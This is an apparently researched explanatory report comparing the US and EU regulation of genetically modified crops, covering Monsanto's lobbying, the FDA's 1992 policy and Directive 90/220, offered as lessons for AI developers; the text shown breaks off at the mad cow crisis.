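# Industry resistance to oversight and the backlash against genetically modified crops, with its lessons for AI developers

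## What are genetically modified crops, and who decides whether they may be sold?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant variety whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory by inserting DNA, often from another species. American farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996. In 2025, farmers worldwide grew a record 216 million hectares of them, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Hardly any of that land is in the European Union (EU). Much the same companies wanted to sell GM seed in the United States and the EU, but the United States adopted it within a few years, while the EU blocked almost all planting.

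Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People now compare them with the GM crop industry because both have asked for government rules and then argued over how strict those rules should be, and both have faced a wary public. The GM dispute is thirty years old, so its results can be studied.

### Making a GM crop

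The main tool for genetically modifying plants came from *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes disease in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. In the early 1980s biologists learned to make it carry a gene of their choosing instead. *Mendel in the Kitchen* (Fedoroff, 2004), a molecular biologist's defence of GM food, describes one early attempt. Roger Beachy of Washington University in St. Louis wanted to protect plants from a virus by giving them the gene for the virus's protein coat. He joined that gene to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, and put both into a ring of DNA for the bacterium to deliver. The bacterium delivered them, but the promoter was so weak that the plants made almost no coat protein. Scientists at Monsanto, the St. Louis chemical company funding the work, had a stronger promoter, taken from a cauliflower virus,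 which they were keeping as a trade secret. Plants given the coat protein gene with that promoter resisted infection.

Researchers can also shoot DNA into plant tissue with a "gene gun". Either way, they must then grow whole plants from the altered cells, find the ones in which the new gene works, and cross those with varieties that farmers want to grow. A team from Cornell and the University of Hawaii did this for papaya, to protect it from a virus that no known variety could resist. They found their first resistant plant in 1991, a year before the virus turned up in Hawaii's main growing district. In their large field trial, every plant without the new gene caught the virus within a year, while only three plants with the gene showed symptoms.

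### What the seeds did for farmers

Papaya is an exception, though. Two other traits cover nearly all the land under GM crops.

A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller that would otherwise kill it. Monsanto sold the herbicide Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, and its Roundup Ready soybean let a farmer spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. A Bt crop makes a protein taken from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. When a caterpillar eats the plant, the protein kills it by breaking down cells in its gut, so the farmer needs less insecticide. Many seeds now combine both traits. Farmers adopted herbicide-tolerant seed quickly. The US Department of Agriculture's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* reports that it was planted on 17 percent of American soybean land in 1997 and 68 percent in 2001.

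Shoppers gained very little from most GM crops. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption...*, a case study of how new kinds of food catch on, points out that most of these crops brought small savings in cost and small gains in yield, which nobody can see or taste in a bottle of soybean oil. The first GM food on sale was different. Calgene, a small Californian company, launched the Flavr Savr tomato in 1994. It had a gene that slowed softening, and it came with a label on the wrapper and a free telephone number for questions. People bought it. But Calgene's staff knew more about genes than about fruit, and they packed some lorries so badly that they had to shovel the tomatoes out. The tomato never made a profit, and Monsanto bought the company in 1997.

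Monsanto's larger rivals included Pioneer Hi-Bred, an Iowa company that sold maize seed, and the European firms Novartis (Switzerland), AgrEvo (Germany) and Zeneca (Britain). European industry had also invested in GM crops, which complicates any theory that Europe was simply shutting out an American product.

### Asilomar

Scientists started the argument over genetic engineering a decade before anyone had altered a plant. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from two viruses and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Mohorčich recounts that he held back because he feared the altered bacterium might spread to people. In 1974 Berg and other biologists publicly called for a pause in such experiments. The next year about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on voluntary precautions, such as building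 containment into the design of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the country's biology, issued guidelines based on those precautions.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had warned that regulating recombinant DNA research would itself make people think it was dangerous. Fedoroff believes events proved him right, but her account also includes some support for the precautions. Officials gradually relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents failed to happen. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health, later complained that others had overreacted, but he still held that scientists should start cautiously when a risk is uncertain.

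### Product or process

When companies wanted to move genetically modified plants out of the laboratory, governments had to decide what should trigger a safety review. In 1986 the United States announced a product-based approach, in which the trigger is the characteristics of the finished plant or food, regardless of how it was made. In 1990 the EU wrote into law a process-based approach, in which the use of genetic engineering triggers the review.

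In practice the American system is a hybrid. Fedoroff notes that only crops altered by molecular techniques have to go before at least two federal agencies. She contrasts them with the work of Shivcharan Maan, a breeder in North Dakota who patented a way of making hybrid wheat in 1979. He put the nucleus of a wheat cell into a cell of goat grass, a weed, and soaked seed from the resulting plants in a chemical that causes mutations. He then planted 45,000 of their offspring in the field, kept 39 plants and ploughed in the rest. No agency had to approve any of it. This difference in treatment is hard to defend if safety depends on the plant rather than on how it was made, but it could be an argument for checking Maan's wheat as much as for leaving GM crops alone.

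European law also rests on the precautionary principle, the view that regulators may restrict a product before harm is proved if the evidence is uncertain. The case for it is strongest where a mistake would be hard to undo, as is clearly possible with living things that breed. Critics often object that some uncertainty always remains, so a product's opponents can keep asking for more studies. The United States has applied the same idea in other areas. The Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals. In 1976, a federal appeals court upheld a limit on airborne lead, reasoning that regulators may act before harm occurs.

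### One soybean, two systems

The Roundup Ready soybean went through both systems in the mid-1990s. In the United States three agencies had a part in it.

USDA regulates plant pests, which it lists as including *Agrobacterium* and the cauliflower virus, so its rules covered any plant with DNA from either one, including this soybean. Monsanto needed the department's permission for field trials. After the trials, it petitioned USDA to stop regulating the plant, and had to describe the inserted genes, how the plant grew and how growing it affected the surroundings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of most food. Under a 1992 policy, it treated GM food much like any other, and Monsanto consulted it voluntarily, providing data that compared the new beans with ordinary ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides. It would have reviewed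 the insecticide that a Bt plant makes, but this soybean made none, so the agency only had to decide how much glyphosate residue to allow in the beans. Once the agencies had finished, Monsanto could sell the seed. The food needed no special label, and the permission did not expire.

The EU divides the decision among more people. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, passes EU laws, now jointly with the elected Parliament. The Commission, the EU's executive, carries them out, and the member states vote on individual products. Monsanto had to apply for approval of its soybean because it had used genetic engineering; the bean's traits were secondary. It sent a file with an environmental risk assessment to the authorities of one country, Britain. Once Britain approved, the other member states could study the file and object. If any did, the Commission had to draft a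 decision and put it to a weighted vote of the member states. The soybean was approved in 1996, for import and processing only. Any government that saw a risk to health or the environment could still provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory.

A company applying today must meet more requirements. The EU's food safety authority assesses the application, the food must be labelled, and the authorisation must be renewed every ten years. The holder must also monitor the crop after approval and report the results, as the European Commission's *About monitoring plans and reports* describes. Since 2015 each member state has been free to refuse cultivation on its own territory, and only nine chose not to use that right.

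Regulators in the United States and the EU consider some of the same scientific questions, but the two systems differ most in how many people can block a crop. In the United States, a crop needs the agreement of specialists at a few agencies, while in the EU it also needs the support of enough national governments, whose ministers have to consider voters.

### Where GM crops grow now

American farmers planted GM seed on 95 percent of their soybean land, 92 percent of their maize land and 94 percent of their land for upland cotton, the main American type, in 2026, according to USDA's *Acreage* (2026). Those shares amount to about 72 million hectares, based on the crop areas in the same survey. The American total including smaller crops, such as canola and sugar beet, was 75.4 million hectares in 2024, according to Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025), and it barely changed in 2025.

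Only one GM crop is grown in the EU, a Bt maize called MON810, and only Spain and Portugal grow it. Spain had an estimated 69,411 hectares in 2024, based on the amount of seed supplied (Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación, *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España*). In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a USDA report on Spain, Guerrero (2025) expected almost 70,000 hectares for 2025. Portugal had 575 hectares in 2025, according to its food and veterinary authority, DGAV (2026). The United States plants roughly a thousand times as large an area of GM crops as the EU. About nine-tenths of the Spanish area is in Aragon, Catalonia and Navarre, where the corn borer, the caterpillar that MON810 kills, is a constant pest.

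In 1998 the EU authorised MON810 maize for ten years, and its maker asked for a renewal in 2007. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops critically, points out that the Commission has never answered. The maize, which Guerrero calls obsolete, stays legal in the meantime.

Europe uses more GM material than its planted area suggests. Guerrero reports that Spain's livestock industry depends on imported GM soybeans and maize, while most food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients from their products to avoid having to label them. Spanish shoppers seldom see a GM label, though the pork they buy may well come from pigs that ate GM soy.

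### Is the food safe to eat?

Reviews of the science agree that the GM foods now on sale are as safe to eat as their conventional counterparts. The fullest is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a committee of twenty heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public submissions. It found no substantiated evidence of a difference in risk to human health. One of its tests compared disease patterns in North America, where people had been eating GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less. Food Business News' *Genetically modified corn crops* quotes the committee's finding that cancer patterns were generally similar in both places and that the data did not support a link between GM food and obesity, type 2 diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Comparing whole populations like this would expose a large effect but could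 miss a small one, and the committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

Later studies reach similar conclusions but add little evidence. In the animal studies covered by *Genetically Modified Plants in Agriculture*, a 2026 review, GM feed killed no animals and had negligible effects on other measurements, but most of the trials lasted only 26 to 90 days. In *Genetically modified foods and human health*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared disease rates with the dates on which countries first authorised GM products and found no consistent pattern, but authorisation dates are a rough measure of what people ate. The paper also has errors, listing India in one place as a country that has not approved cultivation and in another as the fourth-largest grower, so the National Academies are a better source.

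All of this concerns products that have passed a review. A gene that changed a food's nutrients, or one from a plant that causes allergies, would raise separate questions. For this reason, *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, another 2026 review, makes its favourable conclusion conditional on case-by-case assessment.

### What people still dispute

The environmental record is more mixed, although the National Academies committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems. Bt crops reduced insecticide spraying, and farms growing them tended to have more kinds of insects than farms that sprayed conventional varieties. Where farmers spray herbicide-tolerant crops with the same chemical year after year, weeds evolve resistance, and in many places some now survive glyphosate. Farmers used fewer kilograms of herbicide per hectare when they first adopted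 these crops, but the reduction generally did not last. The committee thought weight was a poor measure, since some herbicides are far more harmful per kilogram than others.

Insects adapt as well. American regulators required Bt plants to carry a high dose of the protein and farmers to keep refuges of ordinary plants nearby, where susceptible insects could survive and breed with the rare resistant ones. That seems to have worked, but in India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, now widely resists two Bt proteins. In Spain, teosinte, a wild relative of maize, turned up in 2014. Testbiotech's *Transgenic maize cultivation in Spain*, written by critics of the technology, warns that teosinte can cross with MON810 and produce vigorous hybrids that make the insecticide themselves. The EU's food safety authority has asked for field data on this.

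The committee's chairman, Fred Gould, told reporters that "farmers in general are gaining" financially (Medical Xpress, 2016). The gains are smaller than the industry's claims about feeding the world suggest. Experiments show that the traits protect yields where pests or weeds are bad, but the committee saw no change in how fast American yields were rising after farmers switched to GM seed. Researchers still disagree about how much the traits add to what ordinary breeding would have achieved.

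People also object to companies' control over seed, and safety data cannot settle that objection. Companies hold patents on many of the genes and on the methods for inserting them, and those patents apply to public researchers too. The Hawaiian papaya was a university project whose seed was meant to be free, but the growers' committee had to negotiate licences with Monsanto, two other companies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before farmers could have the seed.

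## Did American biotechnology companies resist regulation or ask for it?

Three New York Times reporters, Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), argue in *Biotechnology Food* that Monsanto lobbied for federal rules on GM crops before it had any to sell, then a few years later wanted to get its foods to market without them. They drew on confidential industry records, court documents and interviews with former executives, and they believe the company got its way both times. Henry Miller, who handled biotechnology issues at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, agrees that the big companies got their way, but he thinks the regulation they wanted was excessive. Each account explains only part of the record.

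### Lobbying for rules

The Reagan administration was cutting regulation across the economy, and some agency heads saw no reason to treat biotechnology differently. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA until early 1985, doubted that his agency should regulate field trials at all. People who attended an early meeting told the reporters that this resistance ended only after Monsanto executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that make their own pesticides.

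The White House formed a working group on biotechnology in spring 1984 and published a first proposal that December. President Reagan approved the final version on 20 June 1986, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1986), and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it six days later as the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986).

Late that year, four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush. One of them, Leonard Guarraia, recalled, "We told him that we have to be regulated." They thought federal guidelines would calm an increasingly nervous public, and that without such rules consumers might reject the whole technology.

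Eichenwald and colleagues open their article with this visit and write that the White House complied in the following weeks and months, but they name no rule that resulted from the visit. The framework was already in effect, so the visit cannot have produced it. Monsanto's earlier lobbying may well have influenced the framework, and the visit may have contributed to the detailed rules that came later, such as the one USDA issued in June 1987.

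Peck (2020) relies less on lobbying to explain the framework and its long survival. She attributes both to an imbalance in how the political branches deliberate, and sees no public consensus behind the framework. The administration could settle the matter by publishing a notice, while a new law had to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, so companies that were happy with existing law only had to wait.

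### What the framework did

The framework created no new law. The working group concluded that existing statutes were mostly adequate, and it divided products among the FDA, USDA and EPA by use. It decided against asking Congress for a new statute, saying that existing laws would protect the public and give companies certainty sooner, and that the products were too varied for one law to cover. The group also wanted enough flexibility to avoid holding back what it called an "infant industry".

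Successive administrations kept to this approach. Marden (2020), in *Risk and Regulation*, describes its three parts: regulators looked at the product, presumed that genetic modification carried low risk, and applied existing federal standards. Someone could accept the first part and reject the other two, though people often treat all three as one idea.

Some scientists thought the framework had gaps. Representatives of the Ecological Society of America and the American Society of Microbiology criticised it in a July 1986 news report, which Fogelman cites in a legal analysis. According to the report's headline, the framework could miss "full review of some harmful products".

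The old laws also fitted some new products badly. Advanced Genetic Sciences wanted to spray crops with "ice-minus" bacteria, which, unlike ordinary bacteria, did not help ice form on leaves. The EPA could review them as a pesticide only by classifying frost as the pest. In April and May 1987, researchers sprayed the bacteria on strawberry and potato plants in two California towns. The regulations called for protective suits and respirators, and photographs of scientists wearing them among the strawberries went around the world. Monsanto had expected rules to reassure people, but this one frightened them, much as the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had warned that the earlier controls on laboratory research could.

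Later trials went better. David Glass of Biotechnica Agriculture, which ran its own field tests, told a panel that firms could win local support if they handled their proposals properly (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989, in *Enforcement of Regulations*).

### Critics as advisers, and a hormone for cows

Monsanto's president, Earle Harbison, took charge of its biotechnology programme in June 1986 and appointed a committee of 13 executives to run it. He expected to spend at least a decade winning over environmental groups and the public.

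In a working draft dated 13 October 1986, the committee listed the obstacles it foresaw: organised opposition from environmentalists, opportunism among politicians, and reporters who knew little about the subject. It also listed harder problems, including the ethics of "tinkering with the human gene pool" and the lack of any commercial reason to take the technology to poor countries, where it would probably do the most good. The committee planned to seek endorsements in both parties' 1988 election platforms. It also hoped consumer and environmental groups would come to support biotechnology and "serve as regular advisers to Monsanto".

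It is unclear how much these advisers could have changed. The passages that Eichenwald and colleagues quote are about persuading critics, and none mentions changing or delaying a product because critics objected. The company soon had to decide whether to do so, and it went ahead despite objections from its own staff.

The product was a growth hormone that Monsanto made in genetically altered bacteria. Some members of the committee wanted to begin with a version for pigs, which would give farmers bigger, leaner animals. The company instead chose bovine growth hormone, which makes cows produce more milk, because it was further along in development. Virginia Walbot, a Stanford biologist, compared the choice to Edison introducing the public to electricity with the electric chair. Several executives protested that tampering with something children drink would cause a national outcry, and it did.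 Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had fought biotechnology experiments for years, joined forces with family-farm groups that feared a fall in milk prices. Some supermarket chains shunned the hormone, and several dairy states moved to ban it.

Harbison later admitted it was a mistake. The FDA approved the hormone in 1993, and protests followed but subsided the next year, according to a timeline in Pelletier (2005), *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy*. The former executives who spoke to the Times blamed the industry's troubles mainly on the managers who replaced them. But their own team chose the hormone, while its policy of patient consultation was still in place.

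### Regulation without legislation

The trade associations took much the same line as Monsanto. Richard Godown, president of the Industrial Biotechnology Association, spoke on the same panel as Glass. He said industry had learned long ago that without a government body's independent review, "products will not succeed with the public". But when asked about the new legislation that environmental groups wanted, he opposed it. He argued that every legislator would add a favourite worry to the bill, and that companies would then have to wait for the courts to interpret it. He also looked forward to a time when the existing rules could be reduced.

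These positions are consistent. A company gains public confidence from having a reviewer, but it has to pay for whatever the reviewer demands. If its main aim is to reassure people, it will want the cheapest review that will reassure them. However, people trust a reviewer partly because it can refuse approval.

Two environmental groups were represented on the panel. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund agreed with industry that rules should depend on the product. She said that a carnation with a new colour is not a threat merely because it came from a laboratory, but that a microbe that has gained a toxin gene does need checking. However, she thought officials were stretching old statutes beyond their intended purposes, and she wanted a new law that put the EPA in charge. Margaret Mellon of the National Wildlife Federation added that the framework did not cover fish or any other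 vertebrates.

Industry did not always get the rules it asked for. The EPA had been trying since 1984 to write a rule for genetically altered microbes under a law on toxic chemicals. *Biotechnology* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes why the rule had taken so long. The EPA sent a draft for White House review in 1988, but the White House's science committee on biotechnology thought it would cover more organisms than the risk justified, and the EPA withdrew it in February 1989. The agency wrote another version to fit guidance that the White House issued in 1990, but new guidance in February 1992 dropped the definition on which that version relied.

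Three biotechnology trade associations told GAO that the lack of a final rule was making it harder to plan and to raise capital. According to Pelletier's timeline, the EPA did not finish its regulations until 1997. Officials who disliked regulation on principle delayed a rule that the industry wanted settled, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Eichenwald and colleagues that the industry got whatever Monsanto wished for.

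### The 1992 policy

Robert Shapiro, who had run Monsanto's NutraSweet unit, became head of its agricultural division in 1990 and soon took over its biotechnology strategy. Former executives told the Times that he shelved the slow consultation programme and began using the company's influence in Washington. Will Carpenter, who led the biotechnology strategy group until 1991, says he warned Shapiro against this, without success. Shapiro declined to comment for the article, though he had publicly conceded in 1999 that the company had been arrogant.

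On 26 May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced the FDA's policy on GM food as part of the administration's "regulatory relief" programme. Quayle chaired the Council on Competitiveness, a White House body whose job was to reduce the burden of regulation.

American food law gave the FDA two ways to handle GM food. A company that wants to put a new chemical in food, such as a preservative, must first satisfy the agency that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm. Whole foods, such as a new variety of potato, need no approval, and the agency acts against one only if it turns out to be dangerous. GM food resembled both, since it was a whole food to which its developer had deliberately added something.

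In its *Statement of Policy* (1992), the FDA decided to treat most GM food as whole food. It presumed that the added DNA was safe, along with any protein, fat or carbohydrate much like those already in the diet. Only a significantly different substance, such as a new protein sweetener, would be likely to need approval. The agency published flow charts to help companies decide what to test and encouraged them to consult its scientists, but it did not require them to do either. Companies that consulted the FDA got a letter in which the agency said it had no further questions, which Pelletier distinguishes from an approval.

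Under the policy, companies were still responsible for the safety of what they sold, and the FDA could seize unsafe food or prosecute the seller. Companies also had to label a food if it had changed in a way that mattered to the people eating it. The agency's example was a tomato containing a peanut protein that might cause an allergic reaction. The agency saw no reason to require a label just because a company had used genetic engineering.

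Pelletier argues that, in practice, the FDA's policy was to ask companies to concentrate on the changes they intended. If the process also changed the plant in unintended ways, the FDA would deal with the problem after the food was on sale.

Monsanto was probably less responsible for this than the Times account suggests. The FDA had proposed in December 1984 to regulate GM products no differently from others, years before Shapiro had any say. *Another rejection of Quayle* (Herbst, 1993) reported that the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, told Congress that the food policy did not carry on the legacy of Quayle's council. The evidence that Shapiro changed the company's approach comes largely from executives who had disagreed with him.

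In 1986, the Office of Science and Technology Policy promised that each regulatory review would require a company to demonstrate a product's safety to the agency before selling it. But under the 1992 policy, most GM foods did not have to go through a review at all. In the same document, the FDA noted that industry representatives had asked for "strong but appropriate oversight" to maintain public confidence. A voluntary process was an odd way to do that, and that year about 4,000 people asked the government for labels.

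### Objections inside the FDA

Some of the FDA's own scientists had argued against the policy while it was in draft. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist and one of 17 government scientists working on it, knew from studies that inserting a gene into a plant could unintentionally create toxins. He called the claim that there were no worrying side effects the "industry's pet idea" and complained that "there is no data to back up their contention". Gerald Guest, who directed the agency's centre for veterinary medicine, wrote that he and his colleagues saw ample scientific justification for requiring tests and a government review of each GM food. Three toxicologists wanted a limited toxicology programme.

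The public learned of these memos through a lawsuit. Steven Druker, a lawyer who wanted mandatory testing and labels, sued the FDA in 1998 with a coalition of scientists, religious leaders and public interest groups. The agency had to hand over more than 44,000 pages. In *Lawsuit in U.S.A. Uncovers Disagreement Within FDA Over Safety of Biotech Foods*, Druker (1999) accuses the agency of overruling its experts to promote the biotechnology industry.

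His quotations are selective. He cites Linda Kahl, an FDA compliance officer, as writing that genetic engineering and traditional breeding "lead to different risks". *Documents Show Officials Disagreed on Altered Food* (Burros, 1999) reports that she went on to say that nobody had data on which risks were greater, and that they might be lower for GM food. She objected that the agency was hiding a real difference to stick to its doctrine of regulating products. She later helped write the agency's public explanation of the policy, *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties* (Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl). She may have come to accept the policy, or explaining it may just have been part of her job.

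James Maryanski, who coordinated biotechnology at the FDA, told Burros that he had asked for the comments and taken them into account. The agency also had a scientific case. Every method of breeding can produce unexpected effects. In the 1970s, conventional breeders crossed a potato with an inedible wild relative and got a new variety with potentially harmful levels of solanine, a natural poison. Breeders find and discard such plants during years of trials. Genetic engineering controls more precisely which gene goes in, so the agency expected its results to be, if anything, easier to predict.

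In 1989 the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academies, had backed the product-based principle. But the council was considering the release of organisms into the environment, and the principle specifies what regulators should examine but not how strictly. Goldburg accepted the principle and still wanted stricter rules. The argument from precision is also incomplete, because the FDA acknowledged that inserted DNA lands more or less at random in the plant's chromosomes, where it can affect other genes.

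A federal court dismissed Druker's suit in September 2000. According to FDA (2000), the judge deferred to the agency's view that GM foods as a class needed neither approval nor a special label. The ruling meant that the policy was lawful, not that the science behind it was adequate.

The FDA's presumption has held up for the foods that companies sold, as the National Academies found in 2016. But Pribyl was right that the data were missing in 1992. The agency made a reasonable guess and presented it with more confidence than its own staff had.

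### Miller's account

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it oversees. Critics of GM food who allege capture usually mean that the agency is too lenient, whereas Miller means that its rules are so demanding that only large companies can afford to meet them.

Miller told the Times in 2001 that government agencies had "done exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". Activists have quoted the line ever since as proof that the rules were too weak. In *Lies, damn lies and genetic engineering*, Miller replies that he meant the companies had asked for more regulation than the science justified and got it.

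Miller is surely right about what he meant. He had spent years arguing against special rules for genetic engineering, and Monsanto's people resented him for it. Carpenter complained that Miller more or less called them traitors. Guarraia thought Miller had done more harm to biotechnology than Rifkin, by setting the government against its critics. But Miller also quotes the article selectively. He includes its statement that the government adopted rules whenever Monsanto's strategy required them, but omits the next sentence, which describes how the White House introduced a policy of self-policing once the company wanted to be rid of regulation. The reporters applied his remark to both the rules and the self-policing.

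Miller sets out his case more fully in *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, written before the November 1996 election. He argues that Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Pioneer Hi-Bred dominated the industry's trade associations, and that costly regulation protected them from smaller and more inventive rivals. Officials cooperated, he says, because regulation brought them bigger budgets.

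The rules a company supports or opposes can help show its motives. A company that wants to reassure the public will ask for a respected reviewer and try to keep the cost down. One that wants to shut out rivals will favour expensive requirements, preferably ones it has already met. A company that simply resists regulation will fight anything that could delay or block its own products.

Miller's best example is the EPA's plant-pesticide rule. In 1994 the agency proposed to regulate as pesticides any plants engineered to resist pests, including Bt crops. Breeders had been producing pest-resistant varieties by older methods for decades without such regulation. Scientific societies attacked the proposal as unscientific, but the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the industry's main trade association, supported it.

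The next year an amendment in Congress would have cut off the EPA's money for regulating whole plants that another agency already covered. BIO and Monsanto lobbied hard against it. The amendment remained in place after a 210–210 vote in the House but was dropped in negotiations with the Senate, where a senator from Monsanto's home state chaired the subcommittee in charge. An official of the Institute of Food Technologists, which supported the amendment, said that a vice president from a Monsanto subsidiary turned red at a meeting and promised to keep fighting.

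This is hard to explain as resistance to regulation. A desire to exclude rivals explains it well, because the EPA approved Bt maize in 1995 and companies that had already been through its process had little reason to make it easier for the next applicant. But reassurance also explains it, because Monsanto had wanted the EPA involved with pesticidal crops since the mid-1980s, before it had any products to protect. Miller infers the motive of exclusion from who stood to gain, and he offers no document in which a company gives it as a reason.

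The episode is also hard to reconcile with the Times's account. If Monsanto under Shapiro had turned against regulation in the early 1990s, it should have welcomed the amendment. The company seems to have preferred light rules at the FDA, where stricter ones would have required it to win approval for each food, but to have been comfortable with heavier rules at the EPA, where it knew the officials and the procedure.

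Miller's other main example is weaker. In 1993 the FDA planned to make companies register GM foods before selling them, and BIO backed the plan. In July 1994 BIO told its members that it was driving a hard bargain by accepting registration but refusing approval, although Miller says approval was never a serious option. Republicans won Congress that November and began asking the FDA pointed questions. BIO withdrew its support on 5 January 1995, and the agency quietly dropped the plan.

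Registration would have been a poor way to keep out competitors. Companies were already giving the FDA this kind of information voluntarily, so making it compulsory would have added little burden for most of them. BIO's behaviour looks more like an attempt to win public confidence with little effort, which it abandoned when the politics changed. The consultations are still voluntary, according to FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*.

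Small companies do not fully fit Miller's account either. He lists Calgene among the firms that struggled against high barriers and were bought by bigger ones. But Calgene asked the FDA to review its Flavr Savr tomato before the 1992 policy was final, labeled the fruit voluntarily, and lost money partly because it did not know how to pack tomatoes. Its former chief executive, Roger Salquist, asked the Times reporters, "How could you argue against labeling?" Glass's company also accepted regulation and mainly wanted field trials to become routine. When the trade associations complained to GAO about the missing EPA rule, they were worried that investors would not put up money while the rules were uncertain. Young companies depended on outside investors more than Monsanto did. The complaint concerned microbes, not crops, but it shows that a company can want a rule without wanting to hurt its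 competitors.

Miller's argument about the effects of regulation is stronger. He points out that more than 99 percent of the area under GM crops is planted with a few big commodities such as maize, soy and cotton, and he blames the cost of complying with regulation. A large seed company can spread that cost over millions of hectares, while a university with an improved vegetable cannot. But big companies would have started with maize and soy anyway, because those crops had the most customers, so regulation can explain only part of the pattern.

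### What Rifkin said afterwards

Rifkin called the 1992 announcement "the turning point". He immediately called for a worldwide moratorium and, with others, started the Pure Food Campaign. He told small activist groups abroad that the United States was letting companies sell GM food without tests or labels, and he says dozens of groups in more than 30 countries supported him. If the FDA had required tests and labels, he told Eichenwald and colleagues, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition".

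Rifkin's comment is the most quotable evidence that the industry brought the revolt on itself, but he was looking back nine years later, and it suited him to blame his opponents' policy. His own history also weakens the claim. He campaigned against bovine growth hormone even though it had to get FDA approval, and by 1992 he had spent more than a decade trying to stop biotechnology experiments, many of which had official permission.

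His claim is modest, however, since he said "more difficult" and not impossible, and others in the movement agreed with him. Andrew Kimbrell, another early opponent, said that many people found a voluntary policy unacceptable. Christina Desser, a lawyer who helped to raise money for the campaigns, said that foundations had given several million dollars since late 1998 because they were concerned that companies were regulating themselves. Kimbrell and Desser are interested parties too, but the donations are better evidence than a campaigner's recollection. A required test would probably not have changed Rifkin's mind, but it might have made his argument less persuasive to undecided people.

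The case for labels is harder to judge. Thomas Urban, the retired chairman of Pioneer Hi-Bred, thought that Monsanto should have insisted on them and presented itself as the consumer's friend. Labels would have helped companies answer the charge that they were hiding something. They would also have made GM products easier to avoid, and in Spain, where the law requires labels, most food manufacturers removed the GM ingredients.

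## How did European law turn against GM crops?

The EU passed its law on GM crops in 1990, before anyone was selling them in Europe. The law was stricter than the American framework, but the Commission was still approving crops under it in 1998. National governments then used the law to stop approvals altogether. The EU later wrote tighter rules, which the companies were by then ready to accept.

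### A law to hold the market together

In the early 1980s the Commission was taking a similar approach to the US government. Scientists, companies and the officials then in charge of biotechnology agreed that genetic engineering needed no special law, according to Skogstad (2011), *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, which draws on interviews with European policy-makers.

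Then Denmark and Germany began to regulate genetic engineering on their own. The Single European Act of 1987 had just committed the member states to a single market without internal barriers. A seed that was legal in one country and illegal in the next would be such a barrier, so even officials who saw no danger in GM crops now had a reason to want a European law.

The Commission assigned the draft to its environment directorate because the law would cover the release of living things into fields. The research directorate strongly opposed rules triggered by the use of genetic engineering, but it could not change the draft once the Council had it. The environment directorate argued that people mistrusted the technology and that European companies would succeed only under a common, cautious set of rules. Monsanto's executives had made much the same argument to Vice President Bush.

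Unlike the American industry, which had asked for rules and largely got the ones it wanted, European companies opposed any law that singled out genetic engineering. They had rules imposed on them anyway. Skogstad judges that they were too weak and badly organised at the time to resist much. Their opponents also had allies in the European Parliament, where a proposal for a five-year ban on selling certain products failed by a single vote.

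### How an application moved

The law was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990). Its preamble justified preventive action on the ground that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. It exempted plants bred by mutagenesis, the method of inducing random mutations that Maan had used on his wheat, because breeders had a long safety record with it. (Gene editing later made that line hard to draw, and the EU passed a separate law on it in 2026.)

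The directive set deadlines for the procedure that Monsanto's soybean later went through. The first country's authority had 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more data, to reject an application or send it on with a favourable opinion. The other member states then had 60 days to object, with reasons. If none did, the first country gave its consent, and the product could go on sale throughout the EU.

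If a state objected and the authorities could not settle the matter, a committee of national representatives voted on the Commission's draft. Votes were weighted roughly by population, and approval needed a "qualified majority" of about 70 percent of the total. If the committee failed to approve the draft, the Commission had to submit a proposal to the ministers in the Council. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission was to adopt the proposal itself. The procedure therefore favoured the Commission's proposals.

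Article 15 barred member states from obstructing an approved product, but Article 16 let them ban one provisionally. A government needed "justifiable reasons" to consider the product a risk and had to explain the ban to the Commission immediately. The EU was then supposed to rule on the ban within three months, by the same committee procedure. One government could therefore impose a ban alone, but lifting it required either a qualified majority of governments or a Commission willing to act without one.

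### Mad cows

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed made from the remains of other animals. The British government had told people, based on scientific advice, that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 it announced that it had been wrong and that the disease could threaten people.

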